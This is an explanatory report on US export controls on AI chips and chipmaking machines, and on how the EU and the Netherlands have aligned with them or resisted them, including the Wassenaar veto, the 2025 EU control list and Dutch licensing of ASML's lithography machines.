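# Export controls on advanced AI chips: the European Union between alignment with the United States and strategic autonomy

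## The chips, the machines and the rules that govern them

An export control is a law that requires a company to get an export licence from its government before it ships certain goods abroad, and often before it services them or shares the know-how behind them. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced AI chips out of China. An AI chip here means a data-centre processor for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or H200. The controls also cover the machines that make these chips. Several of those machines come from allied countries, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the rules, needs other governments to restrict exports that the US rules don't cover. The United States has pressed them for years to adopt the same restrictions.

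American export controls affect the European Union both as a buyer of AI chips and as a supplier of chipmaking machines. The EU buys nearly all its AI chips from American companies, so an American licensing decision can cut off its supply. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, so American controls on those machines work only if the Netherlands cooperates. Both facts follow from how the chip industry divides its work.

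### One chip from design to data centre

No country makes an AI chip alone. *Pax Silica*, a January 2026 analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market.

Nvidia designs its H200 chip in California and owns no factory. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised design software. American firms such as Synopsys largely control the market for this software. Elcano names Germany's Siemens as a European supplier, although Siemens entered the business by buying the American firm Mentor Graphics in 2017. Nvidia and its American rival AMD dominate chip design itself, and the EU has no competitor of comparable size.

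Nvidia sends the finished design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC prints the circuit patterns onto silicon with lithography machines, the one step where Europe leads. ASML holds 79% of the world lithography market, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) commentary *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, and it has no competitor in the most advanced type of machine.

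Besides printing, fabrication involves hundreds of steps of etching, coating and cleaning. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's fabrication at advanced nodes, the newest manufacturing generations. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including older generations, rose to nearly 70% in 2025, followed by Samsung with 7.2% and then China's SMIC, according to New Kerala's *TSMC Captures 70% of Global Chip Market as AI Demand Soars* (2026). Europe makes around 10% of the world's chips, according to Elcano. *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, notes that European demand comes mainly from carmakers and industrial firms, which do not rely on cutting-edge chips.

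The processor also needs memory nearby. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and its capacity determines how much of an AI model can sit next to the processor without being split across several chips. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, lead in memory, while Europe has no HBM producer. BIS has controlled HBM separately since December 2024.

TSMC then packages the processor and memory together, side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries signals between them. This process, which TSMC calls CoWoS, was the first major bottleneck in AI chip supply, from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. In the first quarter of 2026, market analysts at Counterpoint Research still considered packaging capacity an increasingly critical constraint. TSMC fabricates the processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished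 chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before.

Most of the finished chips go to American data centres. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025, according to ECFR. ECFR estimated that the EU's planned €20 billion programme of AI "gigafactories" and France's own data-centre plans would together provide only around 2% of world computing supply. Mistral, the French company that ECFR describes as the EU's only developer of frontier models, also depends on American chips.

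So Europe is very strong at one step and weak at nearly all the others.

### EUV and DUV lithography

A lithography machine works somewhat like a slide projector that shrinks the picture. It uses a patterned plate, called a mask, to project light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The exposed pattern guides the etching, and the factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Finer lines let the manufacturer fit more transistors on a chip and use less power for each calculation. Both matter a great deal for AI chips, which carry tens of billions of transistors and run around the clock.

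The wavelength of the light largely determines how fine the lines can be. DUV (deep ultraviolet) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and place a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors. TSMC uses EUV for the densest layers of chips like the H200.

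To build these machines, ASML relies particularly on two German manufacturers, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. It also makes light sources in San Diego. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) describes how American officials came to fear that China would build its own lithography industry, and pressed European governments to control exports of components too. These controls would affect Zeiss, Trumpf and the chemicals company BASF.

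China has no EUV machines, because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one there. A factory without EUV can still print finer lines with a DUV immersion machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and produces more defective chips. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a seven-nanometre chip that SMIC had made without EUV. Calcara and Meyers cite the phone among the evidence that export controls, and the threat of them, sped up China's own efforts. ECFR emphasises that Huawei and SMIC have since struggled to raise their output of chips at seven nanometres and below because they lack better lithography machines. Both can be true, because China can make advanced chips with DUV immersion machines, but in smaller numbers and at higher cost. This is why the dispute between Washington and The Hague has moved from EUV to DUV immersion machines, and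 from new sales to the servicing of machines already in Chinese factories.

### What the United States wants to prevent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the fullest official statement of the American purpose in its December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. BIS argues that advanced chips would help China modernise its military, design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and run mass surveillance. Much of the argument concerns AI. BIS writes that large models can sift information fast enough to be useful on a battlefield and may make it easier to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons.

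The export controls cover chipmaking machines as well as chips because a ban on chips alone would work only until China could make its own advanced ones. BIS describes a decades-old Chinese policy of building an "independent and controllable" chip industry, and treats the equipment controls as the means of holding it back.

Washington has changed how far behind it wants to keep China. According to Elcano, the goal at the start of the Biden administration was a lead of four to five years, and the present margin is six to 18 months. Washington's aim has become less clear under President Trump. In April 2025 his administration barred Nvidia from selling China the H20, a reduced-performance chip the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. By July it had reversed the ban, reportedly in return for 15% of the sales. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has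 about six times the H20's processing performance, for a 25% fee.

In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licence applications covering certain AI chips bound for China, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Only chips already on sale in the United States qualify, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), so Nvidia cannot use this route for a model it designs solely for export. The White House announced a 25% tariff on imports of chips in the same performance range.

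Calcara and Meyers see three conflicting aims in this record: denying technology to a rival, keeping American industry ahead, and using licences as bargaining chips in trade deals. Their reading fits the events better than security alone, which does not easily explain why a chip considered too dangerous for China in April should be acceptable in July. If European governments copy an American control at some cost to their own companies, Washington may trade it away in a deal with Beijing.

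### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The American rules are called the Export Administration Regulations. They apply to everything inside the United States and to American-made goods anywhere. They also apply to many goods that foreigners make abroad and sell to other foreigners. This is extraterritorial control, in which one country regulates transactions between companies in other countries.

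Anyone checking a sale has to establish whether American law covers the item and, if it does, whether the sale needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the regulations' scope, separates these questions, and many items covered by American law need no licence for most destinations.

Two rules determine whether American law covers a foreign-made item. Under the de minimis rule, an item is covered if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. The share is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few states under the heaviest US restrictions. For some goods it is zero. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology, even if the goods contain no American parts.

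To see how the rules combine, suppose a company in the Netherlands assembles an advanced lithography machine and sells it to a chipmaker in China for €60 million. The machine contains controlled American parts worth €6 million.

1. Under the ordinary de minimis rule, American content is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%, well below the 25% threshold for China. The machine is outside American law. With American parts worth €18 million the share would be 30%, and the machine would be inside.

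2. In December 2024 BIS set the threshold at zero for listed types of chipmaking equipment bound for China if they contain an American integrated circuit of a controlled kind. One such circuit in the machine's electronics is now enough, whatever it costs.

3. The Dutch company might replace the American circuit with one from Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, which BIS introduced at the same time, closes that way out. It covers a machine that contains a circuit from a foreign plant if essential equipment in that plant derives from American technology. BIS presumes that this is true of any integrated circuit, because American tools are so common in chip factories. It treats the presence of a single circuit as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

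4. The sale still needs no American licence, because the Netherlands is exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* names 33 countries from which companies may ship this equipment without one. They include Japan and every EU member state except Cyprus and Malta, but neither South Korea nor Taiwan. The exemption also switches off the zero threshold in step 2, so that the 25% test applies again. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot use it.

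The Dutch company still needs a Dutch licence. BIS says it grants the exemption because the governments on the list belong to the international export control regimes and have the legal power to control the key equipment themselves. The exemption also covers any other country that has adopted equivalent controls.

An older provision shows the incentive more clearly. For certain DUV immersion machines meant for making advanced chips, the threshold is zero unless the country of export has put the equipment on its own control list. A footnote in the regulations records that Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands on 9 September 2024, which exempts their exports from the zero threshold. The arrangement leaves the Dutch government to decide on each licence, but it depends on an exemption that BIS wrote and could withdraw. Congress could also override the arrangement, and a bill now before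 it, the MATCH Act, could do so.

AI chips have no comparable exemption. The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing applies to chips bound for anywhere in the world, so an H200 made in Taiwan comes under American law even when the buyer is a data centre in France. TIMEWELL (2026), a consultancy writing for Japanese exporters, lists this rule among those that make no exception for shipments from Japan. Two others on the list target particular companies on the Entity List, the American register of foreign firms subject to special restrictions. An ally can therefore run its own licensing for machines, but American rules still apply in full to its trade in chips.

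### Who decides in Europe

The EU and its member states share the power to control exports. The Dual-use Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, sets the common rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. It is based on the treaty article on trade policy, a field in which the EU legislates for all its members. Annex I is the common list of goods that need an export licence in every member state. Its categories range from nuclear materials to electronics, computers and lasers. They follow internationally agreed controls, according to *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex. For chips and chipmaking equipment, these controls come mainly from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes Russia. The group decides by consensus, so Russia can block new entries.

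National governments grant or refuse export licences. ASML applies to the Dutch authorities, Zeiss and Trumpf apply to the German ones, and the European Commission has no vote on these applications. Bruegel, which would like more coordination, concedes that national licensing has advantages because judging an export requires intelligence held by national services and familiarity with the company, which the Commission often lacks.

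Article 9 of the regulation also lets a member state require a licence for goods outside the common list on grounds of public security or human rights. The 2021 revision expressly added the prevention of terrorism as a ground, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021). The government must notify the Commission and the other member states of these controls, and the Commission publishes them. It issued its most recent compilation in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). The Netherlands has a national regulation of this kind for chipmaking equipment. It defines the machines by the technology they use or the performance they reach, according to CSIS's English translation, *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

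The legal grounds matter politically because a government must justify a new entry as a matter of its own public security, even when it is under pressure from Washington.

Under Article 10, a member state may require a licence for an item because another member state has listed it, but it does not have to. This makes little difference for complete ASML machines, since they are exported from the Netherlands, but it can matter for components. If the Netherlands listed a part that a German firm also exports directly, that firm would need a licence only if Germany chose to require one.

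SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists uneven national implementation among the concerns that had already led to the regulation's last overhaul, which began with a review in 2011 and took effect in 2021. In July 2026 the Commission began another review with a public consultation on whether the regulation is still fit for purpose. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported that the consultation was due to close on 15 October.

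### Between alignment and autonomy

Three terms recur in the European debate. Strategic autonomy is the EU's aim of being able to act on its own decisions in areas that matter to it, with partners where possible. Technological sovereignty applies this aim to technology and means having enough control over chips, computing and software that no one can use them to coerce the EU. Alignment with US controls means adopting controls that have the same practical effect as the American ones, even if their legal form differs.

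Under full alignment, the EU would match every American control as it appeared. Companies would face one set of restrictions, controlled machines would have fewer routes to China, and the United States would have less reason to limit Europe's supply of AI chips. But the United States would in effect decide what Europe could export, and the EU would have to follow whenever American policy was reversed. Under full autonomy, the EU would set its controls without regard to American policy, which it cannot do while its data centres run on American chips and its best machines contain circuits that bring them within reach of American law. Even if the EU made far more chips at home, it would probably still use American design software and factory equipment.

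Europe has reason to stay close to Washington to secure its access to chips, but its sales to China give it reason to keep some distance. China accounted for 33% of ASML's sales in 2025, according to a figure cited by Bruegel. It was also the largest destination for the EU's licensed dual-use exports in 2024, with 25% of their value against 21% for the United States, according to the European Commission (2026). Europe and the United States share security interests up to a point. European governments have their own reasons to keep military technology from potential adversaries, and they worked closely with Washington on controls against Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. However, the member states have no common position on China, as Calcara and Meyers observe.

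Governments also defend their freedom to decide, even when they agree with the substance of a control. The Dutch government itself restricts exports of ASML's machines, but in November 2026 its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the government opposed the extraterritorial reach of the MATCH Act and was working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports this, citing Bloomberg and Reuters, in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the dispute.

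Bruegel wants the EU to gain room for manoeuvre by making itself indispensable to others, rather than by producing everything at home. Calcara and Meyers are less hopeful. Without more structured cooperation, they expect "managed interdependence", in which the EU and the United States bargain case by case and the United States holds most of the leverage.

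## The forums for coordination: Wassenaar, the Trade and Technology Council and the common EU list

Allied governments now normally bargain over export controls case by case, but they used to negotiate most new controls on dual-use goods in the Wassenaar Arrangement. From 2021 to 2024, the EU and the United States also had a working group on export controls in their Trade and Technology Council. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 severely weakened the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 in practice ended the Trade and Technology Council. The EU has since tried to do more through its own common list.

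### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by an American nuclear-security non-profit. The talks coincided with efforts to open the world market in high technology to Russia, which joined at the start. COCOM members could block each other's sales, whereas Wassenaar members agree only on what to control, and each government decides on its own licences.

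A new Wassenaar control begins as a proposal from one government. Specialists from the member states negotiate the technical wording in the Experts Group, which the Netherlands chairs. The plenary meets in Vienna every December and adopts the change if no member objects. The change does not affect exporters until their governments write it into law. The EU does this about once a year by replacing Annex I, the common list in the Dual-use Regulation. Wassenaar's list of December 2024 became EU law in November 2025.

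The 42 members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and every EU state except Cyprus. China and Taiwan are outside.

Since 2022 Russia has used the consensus rule to block updates to the Wassenaar list, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Members still revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites at the December 2025 plenary, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also dropped some temperature sensors that no longer matter militarily. Calcara and Meyers therefore go too far in calling the Arrangement inactive. According to SIPRI, incremental updates continue, but a Russian veto has stopped several additions. These appear to include the controls on AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines that the EU later adopted on its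 own.

The rule also protects Russia's seat, since Russia could object to its own exclusion, and gives it a say over who joins. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* describes one such case, and the European Commission has reported that an unnamed member blocked Albania.

American and European officials discussed in January 2024 whether to exclude Russia from Wassenaar or carry on without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), which drew on a CSIS analysis. The idea became known as "Wassenaar minus one". Like-minded governments each put the blocked items into their own law rather than forming a new organisation.

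### Matching national lists

Hogan Lovells names seven EU members that adopted national control lists for emerging technologies: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. Calcara and Meyers add Lithuania. The lists cover technologies such as semiconductors, quantum computing and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

This method avoids the veto, but Hogan Lovells warns that the lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A company with plants in two member states may therefore need a licence to export a product from one but not from the other. Most EU members had no such list, so a buyer could look for a supplier there.

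How far governments can impose export controls alone is disputed. In CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from spring 2026, Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter write that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control goods that Wassenaar does not cover. This is hard to accept as a statement of law, because Article 9 of the Dual-use Regulation gives the Dutch government that power, and both countries listed chipmaking equipment on their own authority in 2023. Benson and Linafelter are more convincing when they write that both governments prefer multilateral agreement because acting alone hurts their leading companies and exposes them to Chinese retaliation.

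Governments have another reason to adopt such lists, because countries with equivalent controls can be exempted from US licensing for chipmaking equipment.

### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, after several years of disputes over tariffs. American cabinet members and European commissioners met six times, and ten working groups prepared their decisions. One group dealt with export controls and another with secure supply chains.

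The export control group was most useful against Russia. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the group's officials already knew each other and both sides' rules, which made it easier to restrict the same goods quickly. The two sides later drew up a Common High-Priority List of items that Russia's arms industry needed, including microelectronics and computer-controlled machine tools. They also aligned their sanctions on particular companies, as Calcara and Meyers recount.

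The group produced statements of intent on China. At their January 2024 meeting in Washington, ministers promised to align export controls, according to *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, a brief by Bauer and Pandya (2024) for the Brussels think tank ECIPE. Bauer and Pandya nevertheless found the EU passive in the debate. This was a fair description of the EU as a body, although the Dutch government had by then restricted exports of some of ASML's DUV immersion machines.

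The supply chain work led the United States and the EU to agree on two semiconductor arrangements in December 2022. Under the first, an early-warning mechanism, each side alerted the other to signs of a shortage like that of 2020 to 2022, which had stopped car plants on both continents. Under the second, each side told the other what public money it was giving to chipmakers. Both were preparing large subsidies and wanted to avoid outbidding each other for the same factories.

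The mechanism's only real test came in 2023, when China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and the EU and the United States used it to follow both markets. At the Council's last meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, they announced that they would extend the two arrangements for three years. But the arrangements only provided information, and neither obliged a government to share scarce chips or reduce a subsidy. The Council also did not stop Congress from passing the CHIPS and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act in the summer of 2022. Calcara and Meyers note that European governments complained about the lack of consultation on both laws, which offered foreign companies money to build in America.

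The Trump administration did not revive the Trade and Technology Council after January 2025. Calcara and Meyers thought in April 2026 that it was unlikely to return in its previous form. In its May 2026 resolution on AI and trade, the European Parliament still praised the role of such councils with "like-minded partners", but did not name the United States in that passage. The EU also has such a council with India.

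### The White Paper of January 2024

With Wassenaar blocked, the Commission argued for more coordination inside the EU in a White Paper on export controls, published on 24 January 2024 as part of a package on economic security. The Commission wrote that the absence of a common voice "exposes individual Member States to geopolitical pressures", which Calcara and Meyers read as a thinly veiled reference to the rivalry between the United States and China.

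The White Paper made four main proposals. The EU would add items blocked in Wassenaar to the common list once the member states agreed on them. Senior officials would get a forum for political discussion of export controls. Governments would consult each other before adopting national lists, and the Commission would bring forward its evaluation of the Dual-use Regulation to 2025.

The third proposal addressed a weakness in the existing procedure. Article 10 lets Germany, for example, require a licence for a component that only the Netherlands has listed. But the German authorities must first know that a company plans to export the component, judge that the buyer may use it in a way that threatens public security or human rights, and tell the company so. The procedure therefore works one shipment at a time, and a company that hears nothing from its authorities may export without a licence.

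An entry in Annex I, by contrast, applies in all 27 member states from the day it takes effect, and the exporter has to check the list without waiting for a warning. The White Paper's first proposal therefore mattered most, and it is the one the EU has made the most progress on.

### What the EU added in 2025

The Commission adopted the new Annex I on 8 September 2025. Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, had two months to object. The list took effect on 15 November, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* sets out. It was the first to cover a broad set of chip and quantum technologies on which Wassenaar had not agreed. These are the main additions for chips and computing:

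| Entry | What now needs a licence |
|---|---|
| 3A501.a.16 | Chips with a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more |
| 4A507 | Computers, assemblies and components containing such chips |
| 3A502.i | Assemblies with large numbers of reprogrammable logic elements |
| 3B501.f | EUV lithography machines, and the more precise DUV immersion machines |
| 3B501.k and n | Certain etching and deposition machines |
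| 3B501.l and m | Masks for EUV machines and the films that protect them |
| 3B503 | Electron microscopes suited to copying a chip's design |
| 3E505 | Know-how for gate-all-around transistors, the type in the newest chips |

Annex I numbers its controls by origin, with Wassenaar items beginning at 001, missile items at 101 and nuclear items at 201. Every entry in the table belongs to a new series in the 500s. This series very likely consists of items blocked in Wassenaar, although the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) does not label it that way. The regulation's recitals separate changes that the international regimes made in 2024 from "further commitments" that the member states reported on 23 May 2025. The University of Liège also describes part of the update as covering risks on which the regimes could not agree unanimously. Among the electronics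 entries with a Wassenaar number, the main technical change concerned oscilloscopes, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

To apply the test for AI chips, an exporter multiplies the chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If the chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives roughly 15,800, far above the threshold of 6,000. The H20 performs about 148 trillion, so its result is less than 2,400, below the threshold.

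In the legal text, the Commission illustrates its threshold of 6,000 with two examples, but only the first matches it. The first, 750 trillion operations at 8 bits, comes to 6,000, while the second, 300 trillion at 16 bits, comes to 4,800, the main threshold in the American rule. The drafters seem to have adapted the American text and changed only one of the two figures. Nvidia's older A100 scores about 5,000, so it meets the American threshold but not the European one.

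For lithography, the change turns on a constant. The older Wassenaar entry already covered EUV, because it includes every machine with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. It also covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, and it prescribes how to calculate that size:

smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and for ASML's immersion machines it is 1.35. The older entry sets K at 0.35, so the result is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nanometres, and the entry does not cover the machines. The new entry sets K at 0.25, which lowers the result to 36 nanometres and brings the machines within the limit.

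Under a second condition, the new entry covers a DUV machine only if it can align one layer with the next to within 1.50 nanometres. This precision matters most to factories that have no EUV machines and therefore expose the same layer several times. The Dutch government set the same limit in its 2023 national regulation, and since 2024 it has also controlled some less precise machines, which the common list leaves out. The new entry also covers specially designed components, so a German supplier that exports them directly now needs a licence regardless of Germany's own list.

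The common EU list therefore matches American controls closely but not completely. The summary of amendments shows no new entry for high-bandwidth memory, which BIS controls separately. More importantly, the list determines only which items need a licence. Each national government still decides whether to grant one, and Annex I lists no target countries.

### A smaller circle with its own veto

The Commission may update Annex I only to reflect international commitments, so it needed a legal basis for adding items that Russia could block at Wassenaar. It relied on the statement that all member states had accepted the new commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Commitments among Wassenaar members could thus support an EU control without a decision by Wassenaar itself. Russia lost its veto over the EU list, but because every member state must make the commitment, a single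 EU government can still keep an item off the list by declining.

The Commission announced another update to the common EU list on 14 September 2026, which again included commitments that went beyond what Wassenaar as a whole had agreed. The new items include equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks, machines that clean single wafers, and further advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Parliament and the Council again had two months to object, so the list could not take effect before mid-November.

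Larger reforms have moved more slowly. The White Paper planned for an evaluation of the regulation in 2025, but the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* began only in July 2026. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), a resolution adopted on 20 May, calls for a targeted revision to cover advanced AI more fully, because other countries could use such AI for surveillance or defence. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which alone can propose the change.

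National governments are the main obstacle to further coordination. Calcara and Meyers quote some of them as insisting that the Commission "has no role to play" in export controls, but the article they cite concerns arms exports, where governments guard their powers even more closely than they do for dual-use goods. Still, no member state has offered to let the Commission decide on its licences.

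### Which decisions stayed bilateral

Calcara and Meyers wrote their assessment for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation. They see three barriers to closer cooperation: American policy is unpredictable, the EU has no united position on China, and Washington gives little weight to its allies' interests.

In September 2025 the United States extended its controls to companies majority-owned by firms on its export-control lists, then suspended the rule after Trump met Xi Jinping in October. A European government that had copied the rule would have been left enforcing it without the United States.

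The second barrier is real, but the 2025 list shows that it is smaller than it seems. Governments that disagree about China agreed unanimously to control AI chips and DUV immersion machines. It probably helped that the list does not single out any destination and that each government kept the power to decide on sales to China.

The third barrier is a harder problem for their argument, because it existed while the Trade and Technology Council was meeting regularly. The Biden administration reportedly considered using the foreign direct product rule against the Netherlands if it did not tighten its controls. Meanwhile, as Calcara and Meyers point out, some American equipment makers regularly received licences to sell to China. The Council never seriously discussed which ASML machines could be sold there. The United States settled that with the Netherlands, and in 2023 with the Netherlands and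 Japan together. The EU added the resulting limit for DUV machines to its common list two years later.

Wassenaar supplied shared technical definitions, and the Trade and Technology Council exchanged information and helped coordinate sanctions on Russia, on which the EU and the United States agreed. The governments directly concerned made the decisions that would cost one company a large part of its sales, and BIS alone decided which countries to exempt from American licensing. More structured cooperation might have spared the Dutch government from negotiating alone, but the Council's record gives little reason to think it would have changed who made the decisions.

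Calcara and Meyers accept that a grand agreement is out of reach for now. They regard Pax Silica, Washington's newer initiative on AI supply chains, as an American project for allies to join, with little room for dialogue. They suggest a small, informal EU-US group that would share information on chip smuggling and align enforcement in particular sectors, starting with older types of chip, where both sides fear a flood of Chinese exports.

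Even a modest group would need American officials to attend. According to CSIS, BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. Many employees have left, including long-serving experts who negotiated earlier agreements with allies. These controls depend on details such as the value of K or an alignment error of 1.50 nanometres, and BIS now has fewer people who can negotiate them.

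## The Dutch controls on ASML's machines, 2019 to 2025

Between 2019 and 2025 the Dutch government restricted ASML's exports to China in stages, starting with the most advanced machines and then moving to less advanced ones. The United States pressed for most of these steps, while Dutch ministers presented each new regulation as their own decision, made on security grounds.

### The EUV licence of 2019

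EUV machines were already on the common EU list when the dispute over China began, so the Dutch government could keep them out of China without passing a new rule. ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer expired in 2019, and the government did not renew it. The Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry* also dates the EUV restriction to that year. *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (Sterling, Reuters, September 2024) attributes the refusal to American pressure.

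The cabinet set out its criteria afterwards, in a framework for chip technology adopted on 18 December 2020. The framework has three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid undesirable strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher explained it to parliament in a letter of 1 December 2022, which is in the lower house's file on arms exports (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2022). The last two aims are at least partly economic. An official applying them could treat the possibility of helping a Chinese competitor to ASML as a reason against a sale.

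### American rules that missed ASML

On 7 October 2022 BIS barred American companies, including the toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, from supplying China's advanced chip factories without a licence. It also restricted what American citizens and residents could do for those factories. Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer that the rules affected Dutch companies only indirectly, through American subsidiaries and American staff. ASML could keep selling DUV immersion machines to factories that its American peers could no longer supply without a licence.

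Many commenters on the rules warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that acting alone would fail because customers would turn to foreign suppliers and avoid American products. BIS replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the danger was too urgent to wait for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and that it was acting in anticipation of one. Russia could block any such agreement, so Washington turned to the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries whose toolmakers mattered most. Reuters described months of talks in which Washington tried to get both governments to adopt restrictions similar to its own.

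The Dutch parliament learned little about these talks. In December 2022 a newspaper reported an agreement to limit exports of chip technology to China, and MPs asked what the Netherlands would get in return. The answer (Tweede Kamer, 2022) referred them to a confidential briefing and to the letter of 1 December, in which Schreinemacher had declined to discuss what other governments wanted.

In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States, which the British engineering institution IET described as a deal to limit sales to China. The governments published no text, so outsiders can only infer the terms from the controls that followed. Japan began controlling exports of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands followed in September.

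### The Dutch regulation of 2023

Schreinemacher announced the Dutch measure on 8 March 2023 in another letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). The Netherlands would require licences to export the most advanced DUV immersion machines and some deposition equipment, which lays thin films of material on the wafer. She called the selection "surgical". The government would propose the same controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it saw little chance of consensus and would set up a national control list in the meantime. She did not mention China or the January understanding, but wrote that talks with international partners had also shown the need for new controls.

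Derk Jan Eppink, an MP, asked Schreinemacher why she had left out China. She replied that Dutch export policy is neutral between countries (Eppink and Schreinemacher, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*, 2023). Eppink also asked whether machines could still reach China through intermediaries. Schreinemacher thought this unlikely because a buyer cannot easily move such a machine, and because staff from the Netherlands always help to set it up and run it, and this help itself requires export licences. That safeguard may be weaker than it sounds, because ASML hires engineers in China to maintain its machines there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

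The government published the regulation, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. Its alignment limit of 1.50 nanometres, which the EU later adopted, covers ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors but not the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

A company applies to Dutch customs for a licence and names the end user. The minister may attach conditions to the licence or withdraw it later, including for reasons of foreign and security policy. The ministry expected 24 applications at the start and 20 a year after that. It put the initial cost to companies at between €188,000 and €334,000. This covers paperwork but not lost sales, and one DUV immersion machine sells for tens of millions of euros.

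### How Washington used the de minimis rule

The Dutch regulation did not cover the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Within weeks, in October 2023, BIS brought machines of this class under American law by setting the de minimis threshold at zero when the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the rule affected "mid critical" DUV immersion systems for a limited number of advanced factories.

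The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that only Japan was exempt at the time, because it already controlled the machines itself. If the Dutch government did nothing, ASML would need Washington's permission to ship Dutch machines from the Netherlands to advanced Chinese factories. If it put the machines on its own control list, ASML would need permission from The Hague instead.

According to Sterling, Dutch MPs asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to keep up with separate requirements in two countries. Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels* reports that Schreinemacher said the Netherlands had objected to the new restrictions. But she also said the United States was free to act on its own security analysis, and that its reasons were not economic.

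On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, which affected a small number of customers in China. ASML gave no reason. According to Bruegel, the US government has repeatedly lobbied the Dutch government to revoke licences for shipments to China.

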